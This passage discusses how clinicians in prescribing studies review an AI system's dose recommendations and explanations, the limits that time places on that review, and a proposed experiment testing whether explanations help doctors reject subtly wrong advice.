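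Clinicians can also make an independent decision without reviewing the system's reasons. In the simulation, doctors rejected most of the unsafe doses even though the explanations contained no clue that the doses were unsafe. They had already examined the patient and prescribed a dose, so they could compare the recommended dose with their own. This comparison protects patients against extreme errors, but it worked less well in the difficult cases of 2026, where physicians adopted the exact recommendation almost as readily when it was poor as when it was good.

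Time also limits how much clinicians can review. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case in the first prescribing experiment and a median of 106 seconds in the 2026 study. This is enough time to read a short chart but not to examine the records of 100 similar patients. In the 2023 study, clinicians were less willing to accept surprising advice when a patient seemed to be deteriorating. That caution is sensible if the advice is wrong, but it could also lead them to reject good advice that a patient urgently needs.

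Researchers could test whether a display supports independent review by giving clinicians both correct and subtly wrong recommendations, each with the explanation the system produces for it. A comparison group would see the same recommendations without explanations. If the explanations work, clinicians who see them should reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the correct ones.
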